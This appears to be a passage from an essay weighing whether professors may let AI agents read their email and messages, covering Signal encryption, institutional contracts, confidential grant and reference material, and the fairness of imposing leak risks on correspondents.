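Meredith Whittaker is mainly concerned about messages that people have deliberately made private. Signal encrypts a message on the sender's device so that only the recipients' devices, and not Signal itself, can read it. An agent with access to a recipient's apps reads the message after the device has decrypted it. In the interview that Digital Watch transcribed, Whittaker compared this to breaking the "blood-brain barrier" between the operating system and the apps that run on it. The encryption still works, but one participant's agent can expose what everyone else in the conversation wrote.

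Whittaker wants developers to be able to refuse agents access to their apps. This would protect the other people in a conversation, who cannot change the recipient's settings. It would also take a choice away from the recipient, which could be a serious loss for someone with a disability who relies on software to read messages aloud. When the interviewer asked whether her concern was with how companies build agents and not with the whole idea, she agreed, so her position might allow a well-designed exception for such users.

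The best reply is that most email was never private in this way. Google or Microsoft already stores much of it in readable form and scans it for spam, and universities accept this under contract. If an AI company promises not to train on the mail and to delete it promptly, giving it access may not change much. The AEPD lends this reply some support by saying that the legal analysis is the same whether an AI agent, an office assistant or an outside travel agency arranges an employee's trip. Professors have long had assistants who open their mail, and few correspondents object.

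This argument is good when applied to ordinary mail under an institutional contract. It is much weaker for a personal account, which no university agreement covers, and it fails for Signal messages, because no company already holds a readable copy. Its strength also varies among the four items.

| Item | Would a contract that bars training and limits storage be enough? |
|---|---|
| A student's grades | Usually, if the university responsible for the records signed it and controls their use |
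| A grant proposal | No, because the funding agency has to approve the tool |
| A journal manuscript | Only if the journal allows it |
| A reference letter | It would deal with most of the risk from the company, but not with the agent revealing the letter in a reply |

If the agent is like an assistant, the professor should not show it grant proposals, because NIH does not allow reviewers to disclose or discuss an application with anyone else, including an assistant, without authorisation. A human assistant also knows that a reference letter is confidential without being told each time, and can lose her job for repeating it. A contract with an AI company gives the professor someone to complain to after a leak, but it does not give the agent an assistant's judgement.

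### Risks to oneself and risks to others

A person may accept a risk for himself that he has no right to impose on others, but imposing a risk without consent is not always wrong. Drivers impose a small risk on pedestrians every day, and few people think drivers need each pedestrian's consent. Whether it is fair to impose a risk depends on its size, who benefits, and how easily it could be avoided.

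By this standard, letting an agent read routine mail seems acceptable. The added risk to each correspondent is small, and they benefit if the professor replies sooner. It would be absurd to ask a colleague's permission before letting an agent read a message about what time lunch is.

The professor's reasoning goes wrong when he counts only his own loss. Suppose his mailbox contains sensitive information about 1,000 other people, and the agent adds a 0.5% chance each year that all of it leaks. On average, five people would be exposed per year, though most years would expose no one and a year with a leak would expose all 1,000. He might be right that his own 0.5% risk is trivial next to the benefit, but he gets most of that benefit, while almost all of the people at risk get little or none of it.

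The risk to a letter writer grows with the number of recipients. Suppose a third of professors connected their mailboxes to agents, as the most dramatic reading of the show of hands at the IAS might suggest. If a referee sent a letter to a selection committee of five, and each member decided independently whether to connect an agent, the chance that no agent could read it would be (2/3)^5, or about 13%, however careful the referee was.

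A reviewer who has pledged to keep a proposal confidential breaks that pledge when his agent sends it to an AI company, even if the company deletes it within the hour and nobody is harmed. The benefit of using the agent, however large, does not alone justify this, because the people who relied on his promise did not agree to that exception. He could ask the agency, the journal or the referee to release him from the pledge, but the decision is theirs.

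Asking everyone who writes to the professor for permission would be impractical. Keeping the small amount of mail that involves promises of confidentiality away from the agent would be much easier. He could give agencies, editors and referees a second address that he never connects to an agent, and save their attachments where the agent cannot open them. Some confidential mail would still reach the main inbox by mistake, and he would have to read and answer mail at the second address without the agent's help.
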